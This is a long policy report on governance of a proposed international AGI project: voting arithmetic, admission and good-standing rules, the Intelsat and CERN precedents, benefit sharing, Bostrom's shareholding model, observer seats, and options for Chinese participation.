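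Later members would have more influence when the founders disagreed. The United States needs another 14.67 percentage points for a two-thirds majority. If one founder with an average share voted against it, the United States and the remaining founders would have only about 65%. A rich later member that had bought 5% could then supply the missing votes. Nothing could pass against the United States, since all the other members together have only 48%.

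This arithmetic changes if some equity carries no vote. Companies and individuals can buy any part of the 23%, but they cannot vote. The reserve might carry no votes either, because Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit that only members have. If n percentage points of equity carry no vote and the project counts only the rest, the American share of the vote is 52 ÷ (100 − n), which reaches two-thirds when n is 22.

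| Equity without votes | Points | American share of the votes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52.0% |
| The reserve | 10 | 57.8% |
| All the equity for sale | 23 | 67.5% |
| The reserve and all the equity for sale | 33 | 77.6% |

If the reserve carried no votes, companies would have to buy only a little over 12 of the 23 points for the United States to pass major decisions alone. The United States might start with that power, because the project would sell its equity in stages, and most of the 23 points could be unsold on the first day and so carry no votes.

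MacAskill's summary gives the United States 52% of "votes", not just of equity. Taken literally, this would rule out the higher figures in the table. The project could keep the American share at 52% by always counting out of 100, including votes that nobody can cast. But if the reserve and all the equity for sale had no votes, only the founders' 67 points would remain, and a major decision would need 66.67 of them, so any founder with more than a third of a point could veto it.

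The choice of counting rule could give the United States complete control or give almost every founder a veto. In a footnote to the 52% figure, the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, concedes that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's people and argues that the United States might not accept less influence. The footnote does not settle which counting rule applies.

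The summary includes a second safeguard that is not in the treaty's voting rule. A major decision also needs the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore need five other founders however many votes it had, and any four founders, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, could block a decision. Under the treaty's rule, the United States could pass a decision without any of the other eight founders if later members with 14.67 points supported it.

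The omission may be a slip in a draft that MacAskill presents as work in progress. But it matters a good deal to countries outside the project, because the consent rule is their strongest protection against a judgement that only the United States supports.

### Applying to join and staying in good standing

A country that offers the money and accepts the rules could still be refused, but excluding it is a major decision. This probably means that the country gets in unless two-thirds of the votes are against it. The project would then be easier to join than the proposed CERN for AI, where an applicant has to win a vote.

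For good standing, the starting position is much less clear. The major decision is "Whether a non-member is in good standing or not", and MacAskill does not specify what applies until the members have voted. The answer could be decisive when they disagree:

- **Good standing by default.** If 60% of the votes are for declaring Kestria in breach, the motion fails and Kestria keeps its benefits.
- **Good standing only after approval.** If 60% of the votes are for recognising Kestria, the motion also fails and it gets nothing. The United States alone could keep any country waiting indefinitely, because no one can reach two-thirds without it.

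MacAskill's proposal includes no hearing for an accused country, no appeal and no way to regain good standing. The treaty requires that a country "have verifiably not themselves tried" to train a model above the limit without permission. Read strictly, this would disqualify a country forever after one attempt, even if the run failed or a later government shut the programme down. A country that is permanently disqualified has little reason to stop. The members could interpret the rule more generously, but the country would depend on their goodwill.

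The members could also be too lenient, because major decisions are slow to reach and a member that sells a lot to the accused country might vote to protect it. MacAskill wants the loss of trade to work as an enforcement mechanism, which requires outsiders to believe that the members would impose it.

### Have current models already passed the limit?

The limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is fifty times the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Belfield thought training runs could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. If the largest runs grew at a steady rate between those two points, they would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP in about 2026. This is only a rough guide, because leading companies rarely publish how much computation they use, but some of the best American models have probably exceeded the limit or come close to it.

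This would cause the founders little difficulty. They would have to seek approval for future training runs and accept oversight showing that the new model cannot do much to automate AI research. Forethought wants to stop members from training large models only if those models could speed up AI development itself.

A non-member must pass a test of its past conduct, but the test has no starting date. Suppose France, which is not a founder, hosts a data centre with 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, these would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 289 days. If a French laboratory finished such a run before the treaty existed, France might fail the test on the day the treaty took effect. The project would need a starting date or a way to approve old models. It would also have to decide whether a government is responsible for a private company's run, since the treaty mentions only countries that have "themselves"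 tried.

Outsiders could not be sure that the limit would stay the same, because the project may change it as algorithms improve. Neither changing the limit nor permitting a large run is listed among the major decisions. If both needed only a simple majority, the United States could lower the limit alone. Other members might then refuse to declare anyone in breach, but a cautious government would still have to plan for whatever limit Washington chose.

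The word "verifiably" puts the burden of proof on the outsider. It is difficult to show that a country has not done something, particularly if it has bought chips for years and put them in many buildings. The members would probably want inspectors or a register of chips, but MacAskill does not say who would do the checking or pay for it.

The other test bars "cyber attacks or other aggressive action" against member countries. It protects only members, so a country that invaded another non-member would still pass. "Aggressive action" is also undefined. If Kestria stopped selling lenses for chipmaking machines because the project had raised its API price, members might well disagree about whether that was aggressive action or an ordinary trade dispute.

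In return, members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people within their own borders. But the treaty describes no penalty for a member that broke these promises, while a non-member that carried out an attack could lose all its benefits.

### How the real Intelsat grew

Intelsat's founders set out much clearer rules for newcomers. Its interim agreement of August 1964, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), allotted shares to 19 countries. Any other member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, could sign within six months if Intelsat's governing committee approved the size of its share. After that, any ITU member could still join on financial terms that the committee set, and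 the agreement included no political test for applicants.

Existing Intelsat members gave up part of their shares, in proportion, to admit new ones. The agreement's annex gave the United States an initial share of 61.0%. Newcomers together could take no more than 17%, so the United States would always keep at least 50.6%. MacAskill's 23% for later members serves the same kind of purpose, but the founders set it aside at the start, so they do not have to reduce their own shares later.

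Intelsat's rule for important decisions avoided the problem of equity without votes. A decision on any of 14 subjects, including the terms of accession, needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 points from other members. For some subjects, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. The United States could not meet this requirement alone, however large its share became. If MacAskill's treaty required 52% plus a set number of points from other countries, those countries would have the same protection.

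Intelsat also let small countries combine their shares to reach the 1.5% needed for a committee seat. Under the AGI plan, a country with less than 1% has no seat, and MacAskill does not mention groups. Six countries the size of Kestria could each put in 0.2% of the money, 1.2% in total, and have nobody on the board.

Membership grew quickly. Fifteen countries signed on the first day, and the agreement took effect at once for 11 of them, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Vatican, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). Nigeria, Pakistan, Venezuela and Yemen had joined by the end of 1965. Intelsat had more than 80 members by 1973, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*, an archival record. COMSAT (1978), the American company that managed the system in its early years, reported that membership passed 100 in 1977,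 the year China joined. ITSO's *Member States* lists 149 members of the intergovernmental body that survives today.

Only five countries had access to Intelsat's first satellite in 1965. By the start of 1978, COMSAT counted about 120 countries and territories that used the system full-time, and the price of a telephone call from New York to London had fallen from $12 to $5 or less.

A permanent agreement replaced the interim one in 1973. Its text, in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), gave newcomers and outsiders stronger rights:

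- Any ITU member could accede without a vote.
- Every user paid the same rate for the same kind of service, including telephone companies from countries that had not joined.
- Users that were not members could send complaints to the organisation.
- All member countries had one vote each in a new assembly, and no country could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board.
- At least five members from the same region could share a board seat however little they had invested, within a limit on the number of such seats.

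The permanent agreement also protected members accused of breaking the rules. The assembly had to consider a country's defence before expelling it, and legal disputes went to arbitration. MacAskill's proposal could adopt these provisions for judging whether non-members are in good standing, without giving them a vote.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Intelsat had good reason to welcome almost everyone, because each new country gave the existing members more people to call. A new member of an AGI project brings money, and perhaps chips and scientists, but it does not make the model work better for everyone else, and it might bring spies. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the earlier report that introduced the comparison, suggests giving founders full access to the technology and later members only limited access. Joining could then be easy but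 still leave a new member with little control over the system.

Intelsat also did not depend on stopping its rivals. Under the permanent agreement, a member that wanted a separate international system had to consult the others, but their conclusions were only recommendations. The Soviet Union launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small and did Intelsat little harm. A rival AGI could be dangerous even if it had few customers, so under the AGI proposal outsiders must accept a training limit before they receive anything. Intelsat's customers made no comparable promise to limit their own technology.

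The 2025 report acknowledges that AGI would be worth much more than satellites and have more important military uses. Its value could make allies readier to accept American terms, since even a small share might be enormous, but its military uses would make Washington more reluctant to share technology. The report also notes that the United States needs its allies more than it did for Intelsat, because it had a long lead in satellites but relies on foreign companies for chips. This reliance gives countries in the chip supply chain more leverage but does little for most others.

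Developing countries did not help to negotiate the first Intelsat agreement. Within a month of passing its satellite law in 1962, the United States decided to leave them and the United Nations out of the talks. It expected developing countries to want one vote per country, and it feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays. The talks took only two years, and developing countries later joined an organisation that others had designed. Under MacAskill's plan, the founders would likewise design the AGI project before other countries joined.

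The order was tolerable in the 1960s because its terms were to be renegotiated. The interim agreement required permanent arrangements that would be open to every ITU member and give all parties a chance to shape general policy. The United States expected to lose influence in those negotiations, and it did. MacAskill also calls his treaty interim, with permanent arrangements due by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever comes first. But he does not promise later members a part in the new negotiations, and non-members have even less assurance of one.

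The delay could also matter more for AGI than it did for satellites. In the 1960s, both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States could trade future influence for early control. The 2025 report acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make that trade if AI increases its lead. After five years with AGI, it might not need to bargain with other countries.

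Intelsat's later history shows the risk of benefits that depend on one country's motives. According to the Forethought report, the United States built a global system largely to win support in developing countries during the Cold War. Competition later lowered prices in rich countries, and because Intelsat had to charge equal rates, poor countries paid the lower prices too. After the Cold War, their support mattered less to the United States, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

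The intergovernmental organisation, now called ITSO, still had to make sure that the private company served every country, but it relied on the company for money. In 2019, the two could not agree on ITSO's funding, so ITSO began arbitration. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020, which halted the case until the two settled that October. ITSO's own history records the dispute and the company's sale to its competitor SES in 2025.

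An AGI project could follow a similar course. Its major decisions include whether to transfer the technology, and the right to sell it, to private companies. If it did, outsiders would want to know whether the new owners had to keep paying into the reserve and selling them API access. MacAskill does not address this. ITSO's example suggests that a watchdog would need its own funding.

### Objections and the author's doubts

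Several readers have questioned the plan online. One called it a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, mistakenly attributing to those five countries the 67% of votes that all nine founders would hold together. The same reader correctly noted that the United States could make ordinary decisions against the wishes of every other country, and doubted that China, Europe or the rest of the world would agree to such terms.

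MacAskill argues that other countries should join because they would be worse off if the United States built AGI alone. They would have little control over it and at worst could lose all their power. This is a good reason for a close ally to accept a small share. It is less persuasive for a country that could remain a non-member in good standing, which would get many of the benefits without paying and give up only the right to buy chips and a vote that was unlikely to change anything.

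Another reader suggested housing the project in the OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich countries and include all nine founders. More governments would then take part from the start. But the OECD normally decides by consensus, so each member would have a veto, and the US would lose the control that MacAskill thinks it would insist on. Most poor countries would still be outside.

Another objection is that a project with many countries would find it hard or impossible to stop the technology from spreading. A reader raised this in a comment on a forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, and argued that it alone might make the project a bad idea. MacAskill's 2026 plan partly answers this objection. The project would encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

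One technique for splitting the key to the model's weights among the founders is Shamir's secret sharing, which Forethought mentions in a footnote. It hides the key in a mathematical curve and gives each founder one point on that curve. With nine founders, the designers could choose a curve that any six points determine, while five points reveal nothing about the key. The Five Eyes countries could then not recover the key without a sixth founder, and a thief would have to steal points from six governments instead of one. The method does not protect weights that have already been unlocked to run the model.

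Later members would have no part of the key and no access to the kill switches that would let the founders' leaders shut down the data centres. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept even this arrangement. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. The United States would still have a working project if the others withdrew, because half of the computing power would be on its territory.

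Another commenter compared the plan with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology, and argued that the Baruch Plan failed because the race it was meant to prevent had already begun. On this view, Intelsat for AGI may also be too late. MacAskill acknowledges that many of his plan's demands are far from what governments would consider today. He thinks governments might behave very differently if they believed AGI was close, and he wants a detailed design ready in case political opinion changes suddenly.

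He has doubts about the idea itself as well as its details, because an international project could be bureaucratic, make poor decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. One reader replied that private development already carries a huge risk of concentrated power, since a single company might pull ahead, and that the heads of rival companies may have more in common than the leaders of several countries.

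MacAskill has also become more hesitant about the proposal since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that automated AI research will speed up progress only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make their systems safe. If he is right, a monopoly on AGI would be less valuable, and the project's members would have less reason to pay other countries to keep their training runs small.

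## Taking part without joining: benefit sharing, shareholding and observer seats

A country outside a joint AGI project can still have a stake in it. The project might share its benefits, as in Forethought's proposal to reserve equity for countries in good standing. The country might also buy shares in a company that builds AGI, or watch the work as an observer. Only the purchased shares would carry votes, and a country would need money to buy them.

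### What countries could share, and why

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and wider social benefits. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Resources for developing AI**, such as computing power, trained people, data and knowledge of training methods.
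- **Access to AI systems**, through an app, an API or weights that anyone can download.
- **Money**, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them.

People support benefit sharing for different reasons. Some want to reduce poverty. Others want poorer countries to build and regulate AI according to their own values, without depending on foreign suppliers. Governments with leading AI companies may want customers, allies or wider agreement to safety rules. These aims can conflict, because a benefit that the giver can cut off helps win support but leaves the recipient dependent.

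Sharing resources could do the most for a country's independence, but one resource is of limited use without the others. A data centre needs engineers, for example, and many engineers emigrate. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India stayed there. Sharing resources could also create new competitors. Dennis and colleagues cite research on AI races which suggests that a country too far behind to compete might decide to race after all if shared technology closed part of the gap. A joint project that wants outsiders to stay out of the race therefore has good reason to offer them something other than resources.

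A country with access to finished systems doesn't have to pay to develop them. But about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet, and the price can be too high for many of the rest. At the January 2025 price of $20 a month, a year of ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Wider access also makes misuse more likely, although a provider can reduce this risk by offering the model through an API and limiting what users can do with it.

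Money is the most flexible benefit because the recipient can spend it on AI, clinics or anything else, but it is hard to get anyone to pay. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns for a similar purpose, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap. It is also unclear who should receive the money. Governments might misuse it, while paying citizens directly would let foreigners decide how to distribute wealth inside another country.

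### What a provider can take back

Once AGI exists, the project may need other countries' cooperation much less, so those countries would want to know which benefits it could then withdraw. Dennis and colleagues point out that a provider can reduce or end access to cloud computing as it likes, whereas AI capabilities that have spread widely are practically impossible to recall. The other benefits fall between these extremes.

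| Benefit | What the provider could still withdraw | What the recipient would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | All future use | The results of past work |
| API access | All future use | The results of past work |
| Chips | Replacements, and the chips themselves if they contain remote controls | Chips without remote controls, until they wear out |
| Model weights | Later models | A working copy of the current model |
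| Training and research methods | Further teaching | The knowledge |
| A share of profits | Future payments | Money already paid |

Recipients would prefer benefits that nobody can withdraw, but a cautious project would be least willing to hand over some of these, particularly model weights. Money paid in advance is a better compromise because the project could not easily take it back, and the payment would not directly give the recipient a dangerous model, though the recipient might spend it on chips.

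Dennis and colleagues also explain how benefit sharing could become coercive. A government might restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread anyway, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. An arrangement could also begin fairly and become coercive once the recipient depended on it. A country that plans around promised benefits and then loses them may be more vulnerable than it was before the promise.

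### When is a promise of future profits worth accepting?

Dennis and colleagues argue that a country might gain more from shared benefits than from an uncertain race to build AGI, if it finds the promise to share them credible. An example with invented numbers shows how credible that promise would have to be.

Suppose a joint project expects to make $1 trillion in total. It offers the imaginary country of Kestria 0.5% of this, or $5 billion, if Kestria gives up its own frontier training now. Kestria could instead spend $3 billion on a national model that has a 20% chance of earning $20 billion. On average, building alone is worth 20% × $20 billion − $3 billion = $1 billion.

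If Kestria cares only about the average return, it should accept when:

**chance that the project pays × share × total profit > value of building alone**

Kestria should therefore accept if it thinks the chance of payment is more than 20%. Its larger neighbour, Velmark, has better laboratories and could expect to make $30 billion on its own, so the same offer would not be enough.

| Country | Share offered | Value if the project pays | Value of building alone | Chance of payment needed |
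|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestria | 0.5% | $5 billion | $1 billion | More than 20% |
| Kestria | 0.031% | $0.31 billion | $1 billion | Even 100% is too low |
| Velmark | 0.5% | $5 billion | $30 billion | Even 100% is too low |
| Velmark | 6% | $60 billion | $30 billion | More than 50% |

Kestria would get 0.031% from Forethought's reserve, which would divide equity by a fixed formula. The formula doesn't account for what each country gives up. It would pay most countries for not building AGI when they could never have built it, and it might pay the few capable countries too little to dissuade them.

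The chance of payment is hard to judge because Kestria has to give up its programme before the money is due, and by then the project will have its AGI. Kestria could protect itself by keeping its engineers and chips so that it could restart. If a late restart would still be worth $0.5 billion after a broken promise, Kestria would need a chance of payment of just over 11% to accept, instead of 20%. The possible restart would also give the project a reason to pay.

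Paying part of the money early would help even more. If Kestria received $1 billion of the $5 billion in advance, it would do as well on average as by building alone, even if the rest never arrived. The risk would then shift to the project, since Kestria could take the money and start training anyway. Regular instalments, each paid after an inspection, would limit what either side could lose.

The calculation leaves out the dangers of the race. If Kestria thought a hurried national project might cause a disaster, building alone would be worth less to it, and it would accept a smaller share or a less certain promise.

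### Buying shares in an AGI company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI under their host country's laws, and that people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Other countries could then own part of AGI without waiting for anyone to share it. His main example is a single American company, "AGI Corp". He notes that the world was already close to this model in June 2025, when people could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, although a few owners kept control of both companies.

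In the basic version of Bostrom's proposal, countries that invest can keep training their own models. This makes it easier to take part than under Forethought's plan, but shareholding alone would do little to stop a race. He suggests the host government could add licences or chip controls if it wanted only one AGI project.

Even rivals of the United States could invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. A large stake might still bring little influence. Bostrom suggests that different classes of shares could carry one, ten or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy one-vote shares, but the others might be available only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. Some of the 1,000-vote shares might go to the company's founders and other key parties.

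Suppose that, of every 1,000 shares, 900 carry 1 vote each, 90 carry 10 each and 10 carry 1,000 each, making 11,800 votes in total. A country that bought 200 of the one-vote shares would own 20% of the company but only 1.7% of the votes. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that the United States could offer the 1,000-vote shares to countries that helped it restrict exports to its rivals. Investors that wanted real influence might therefore have to take on duties much like those of members.

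#### Protection from the host government

Foreign shareholders would face the danger that the host government might seize the company or tax away its profits once AGI had made it enormously valuable. Bostrom lists several protections:

- The government could promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.
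- The company could put data centres and intellectual property abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort.
- Powerful investors, including Americans, would have a personal interest in defending the company's property rights.
- Several countries could hold keys that together allowed them to shut down the data centres.

For example, nine countries could each send regular electronic signals to the data centres, which would run only while they received signals from at least four of them. No single country could stop the company, but any six could do so by withholding their signals.

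These keys would probably protect foreign investors better than a promise, but the US government would be less likely to accept them. A US government committee can already block foreign investments in companies that matter to national security, or restrict the investors' votes and access to information. Bostrom also expects that rapid progress in AI might require unusually close cooperation between the company and its host government, perhaps with officials working inside the company. Shareholders would then need extra safeguards.

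#### People too poor to invest

Bostrom acknowledges that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but says they would probably have even less under a purely American project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares for these people and let them vote on how to use the shareholders' rights.

He supports this reply with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the United States nationalised AGI and every American had an equal stake, it would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would have no stake.

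This is a good argument against a national project, but it does not show that shareholding is fairer than a joint project. Forethought's reserve would give a poor country a stake without requiring it to invest. If AGI Corp were worth $5 trillion, Kestria would have to pay about $1.6 billion for the same 0.031%. Bostrom accepts that more inclusive arrangements, such as a UN-run project, are possible, but he thinks they would be slow to set up and might not attract the governments and investors they needed.

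#### Objections and replies

Bostrom considers the objection that rivals such as China might build their own AGI even if they owned shares, because the United States could refuse to sell them its most capable systems. He agrees that shares would not make them abandon their projects at present. But he thinks they would have even stronger reasons to compete if they could not invest in the American project, so shareholding might at least make competing less urgent.

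Another objection is that AGI could make the world so rich that nobody would need shares. Even a tiny fraction of the wealth, passed on through taxes or charity, might meet most people's needs. Bostrom answers that such wealth may never arrive, and that governments might not trust a prediction of it enough to stop racing, whereas a share certificate would give them something more definite.

He also concedes that an Intelsat-style project has two advantages. Countries might see a partnership of governments as more legitimate than a foreign company, and they might pay less tax to the United States on their share of the profits.

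Shares would protect a country's income better than its access to AI. When the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June 2026, a foreign investor in the company would have lost access to the models but kept its investment.

### Three tiers for the network of AI safety institutes

Dennis and colleagues suggest that taking part in decisions about AI could itself be a benefit worth sharing. They cite a UN report's finding that 118 countries took part in none of seven recent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. An observer seat would give one of these countries a small role at little risk to the other participants.

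*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposes a three-tier design for the network that includes observer seats. The network brings together government bodies that test advanced AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the paper shortly before the network's first meeting in November 2024.

| Tier | Who could belong | Decisions | Access and work |
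|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent | Full vote | All shared resources; leads working groups |
| Associate member | Countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning | May observe, without a vote | Some shared resources; contributes to working groups |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | No formal part | Selected resources; gives expert advice in particular working groups |

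A small secretariat would give permanent places to the countries with the most developed institutes, probably the United Kingdom and the United States, and perhaps one to three rotating places to other core members. The lower tiers would also be open to participants that core members might hesitate to admit fully, including AI companies and Chinese institutions. Adan and colleagues suggest trying out new observers in groups that work on one project for a limited time, so that if the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project.

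The network does not seem to have adopted the tiers, although it has since published guidance. In December 2025, it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a July meeting in Seoul and lists the same ten members as in 2024 (nine countries and the European Union). Neither announcement mentions associates or observers.

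Companies and civil society groups attended the Seoul gathering, which gave them some of an observer's access without the formal status or a right to attend the next one. Countries outside the network can also read much of its work. The network has published its first guidance for independent evaluators, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a public list of agreed practices. An observer's seat would therefore mainly add access to the discussions before publication.

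### Members, associates and observers at CERN

CERN has three similar classes. Member states vote in its Council, while associate members and observers do not. In 2010, CERN opened membership to countries anywhere in the world and required them to become associate members first.

Associate Member States have a fairly substantial role in CERN. Chile, which gained the status in 2025, can send representatives to the Council and to the finance and science committees, according to AlphaGalileo's *Chile to become an Associate Member State of CERN*. Its citizens can apply for fixed-term jobs, and its companies can bid for contracts. CERN limits the total value of these contracts in line with the country's financial contribution, according to slides by Tsesmelis (2017).

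A country can also choose to remain an associate. CERN's *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus* distinguishes regular associate membership from the form that leads to full membership. In March 2024, Cyprus asked to move to the regular form, and the CERN Council approved the request three weeks later. An AGI project could offer a similar status to countries that want some access but not all the duties of membership.

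Observers have fewer rights. They may attend the Council's open sessions, as CERN explains, and they receive Council documents, according to JINR's *Observer Status* (2014). CERN has usually given the status to states that made large contributions to its machines, which makes it hard for small countries to obtain. CERN planned in 2010 to phase out state observers but later kept the status for countries making "substantial contributions", as Tsesmelis (2020) reports. Two-thirds of all member states must vote to grant it, under a rule CERN cited in a 2022 resolution.

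Observer countries can still take a large part in the research. The United States is only an observer, but 2,007 of the laboratory's users worked at American institutes at the end of 2023, more than at the institutes of any member state (Tsesmelis, 2024). A joint AGI project would probably not give an observer's scientists so much access, because it would have more dangerous secrets to protect.

CERN has also suspended observers. Russia had been an observer since 1991, according to CERN's *Russian Federation*, but CERN suspended its status on 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. CERN's *JINR (Observer status suspended)* records that on 25 March the Council suspended the observer status of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international organisation based in Russia. The Council also decided to suspend joint events with institutes in Russia and Belarus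 and to stop granting association contracts to any more of their scientists, according to the European Physical Society's *CERN Council takes further measures in response to the invasion of Ukraine* (2022).

After these decisions, CERN still had 779 users from institutes in Russia at the end of 2023. A country's seat was partly separate from its scientists' work, so CERN could suspend the seat without ending all of the work.

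Some observer countries have moved up to a higher status. Israel became a full member, and India and Turkey, which were observers in 2014, were associates by the end of 2023.

### What an observer could see in an AGI project

Bostrom's model has no observer role, since a country takes part by buying shares. Belfield's partnership comes closer, because in its last phase adversaries might receive information and perhaps inspection rights. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a European laboratory that would let universities and companies from non-member countries join particular programmes, but this would not give those countries' governments a seat in meetings.

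The safety institutes offer some guidance on what an observer could safely learn. Adan and colleagues think that institutes can share their testing standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident at very low risk. They expect more reluctance to share details of a model's design or techniques for drawing out its full abilities. UK AISI reports that the Canadian institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold material that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards.

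On the same principle, an AGI project could show observers its safety test results, accident reports and reasons for releasing a model, while keeping the weights and training code secret. Observers could also check some of the project's statements. Suppose the project says it trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, using a million H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed, which should take about 29 days. If electricity records showed that the chips had run at full load for 90 days, observers would know that the project might have done three times as much training as it had declared.

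Access to audited accounts would be just as useful to a country promised a share of the profits. Kestria could check whether each payment was the right size and would have earlier warning if the project was preparing to stop paying.

But observers might see only what the project chose to show them. CERN's observers have a right to attend open Council sessions, and an AGI project with the same rule could move difficult subjects into closed ones. AI companies' promises to admit outside evaluators raise similar concerns. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators control what they write, disclose how much access they had, and refuse any payment or other reward that depends on their findings.

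A government might struggle to meet that last condition. If Kestria relied on the project for API access and a share of the profits, and the members could vote to end both, its observer would have a strong reason not to report anything that embarrassed the members. A country that received nothing from the project could speak more freely, but the members would have less reason to give it a seat.

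## Chinese participation: what the proposals say and what they leave open

China could probably build AGI, so it may not accept the share of the profits or observer's seat that might satisfy a country that could never build it. Only the United States has more AI computing power, so a joint project that left China out would have a capable rival from the start. The proposals give China roles ranging from co-leader to adversary, but few explain how it would join.

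### China as a leader or guaranteed member

Of these proposals, the Global AGI Agency would give China the largest role. Justin Bullock, a researcher at the University of Washington, suggested that the United States, the European Union and China lead the agency alongside the major private laboratories. The United Nations would house it jointly with the IEEE, an international association of engineers. Governments would subsidise projects, test models and develop public uses of AI alongside commercial ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Global AGI Agency* (2024). The institute announced a $15,000 grant for the work.

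The announcement does not specify the terms of entry, how the three leaders would vote, what each would pay or where they would keep the model weights. The executive summary of the finished report, *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025), refers to "key AI powers" without naming them and puts international cooperation first in a list of ten challenges. A description of Bullock's project calls the agency "an idealized scenario".

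One part of the design might help rivals work together. Bullock prefers an "open agency", an AGI built from separate parts, to a single system that pursues goals by itself. The parts would follow principles of "structured transparency", which generally means letting people check particular facts about a system without seeing all of it. Chinese and American inspectors might therefore be able to test how the AGI makes plans without getting a copy of it.

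*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a second design, a UN body that would enforce a moratorium and run an international AGI project. According to the Future of Life Institute (2024), all countries could join, and the major AI powers would have guaranteed seats on the executive council, much like the permanent members of the UN Security Council. China would presumably get one of these seats. Its influence would depend heavily on whether the seat carries a veto, as permanent seats on the Security Council do. With a veto, China could block the severe sanctions that the plan threatens against "rogue" projects, including Chinese ones.

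Christoph would offer hesitant countries tailored incentives and a phased entry, but the plan's low compute threshold would make joining difficult. The plan associates AGI development with training runs of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, used more than three times as much compute. Any serious Chinese developer has probably passed this limit many times, so the moratorium could cover much of China's existing AI industry.

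China could also help lead MAGIC, the single laboratory exempt from a worldwide ban. Hausenloy and colleagues name the United States and China as powerful states that could champion the project, and suggest Singapore as a neutral site because it has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both. But they describe the project as possibly beginning with national bans in the United States and "a small group of other nations", without naming China. This leaves open whether China would help write the treaty or be given a finished text. Hausenloy and colleagues would apply export controls to countries that did not sign, but they do not promise that the United States would lift its existing controls on China if China signed.

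### Belfield's fifth phase: reassurance without membership

The Future of Life Institute also funded Belfield, who reaches the opposite conclusion. Belfield calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable", arguing that frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics and that spies would very likely steal the models. Belfield would include Taiwan among the allies that start the partnership, and considers the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC the most important of the foreign companies on which American AI depends.

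China would have to wait until the fifth and last phase, when it would be offered agreements instead of membership. The restrictions on its chip supply would continue and tighten. Belfield expects China to object, and to fear for its security, its sovereignty and the survival of its political system. A rival that thought it could not win the race would have three options: accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten measures such as cyberattacks, blockades and military strikes. The fifth phase should make an agreement more attractive.

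The partnership could reassure China in several ways:

- **Allies as witnesses.** The United States would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret if it had to persuade allies and companies to take part.
- **Advance information.** Members would have to tell one another when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. They could pass some of this on to China.
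- **Redacted test results.** China could see parts of the risk assessments made before training and of the tests made before release.
- **Gradual spending.** Because the partnership would grow in steps, a member would struggle to hide a secret project of similar size.
- **Remote checks.** Cryptographic methods could confirm facts about the partnership's chips without revealing what they were calculating.

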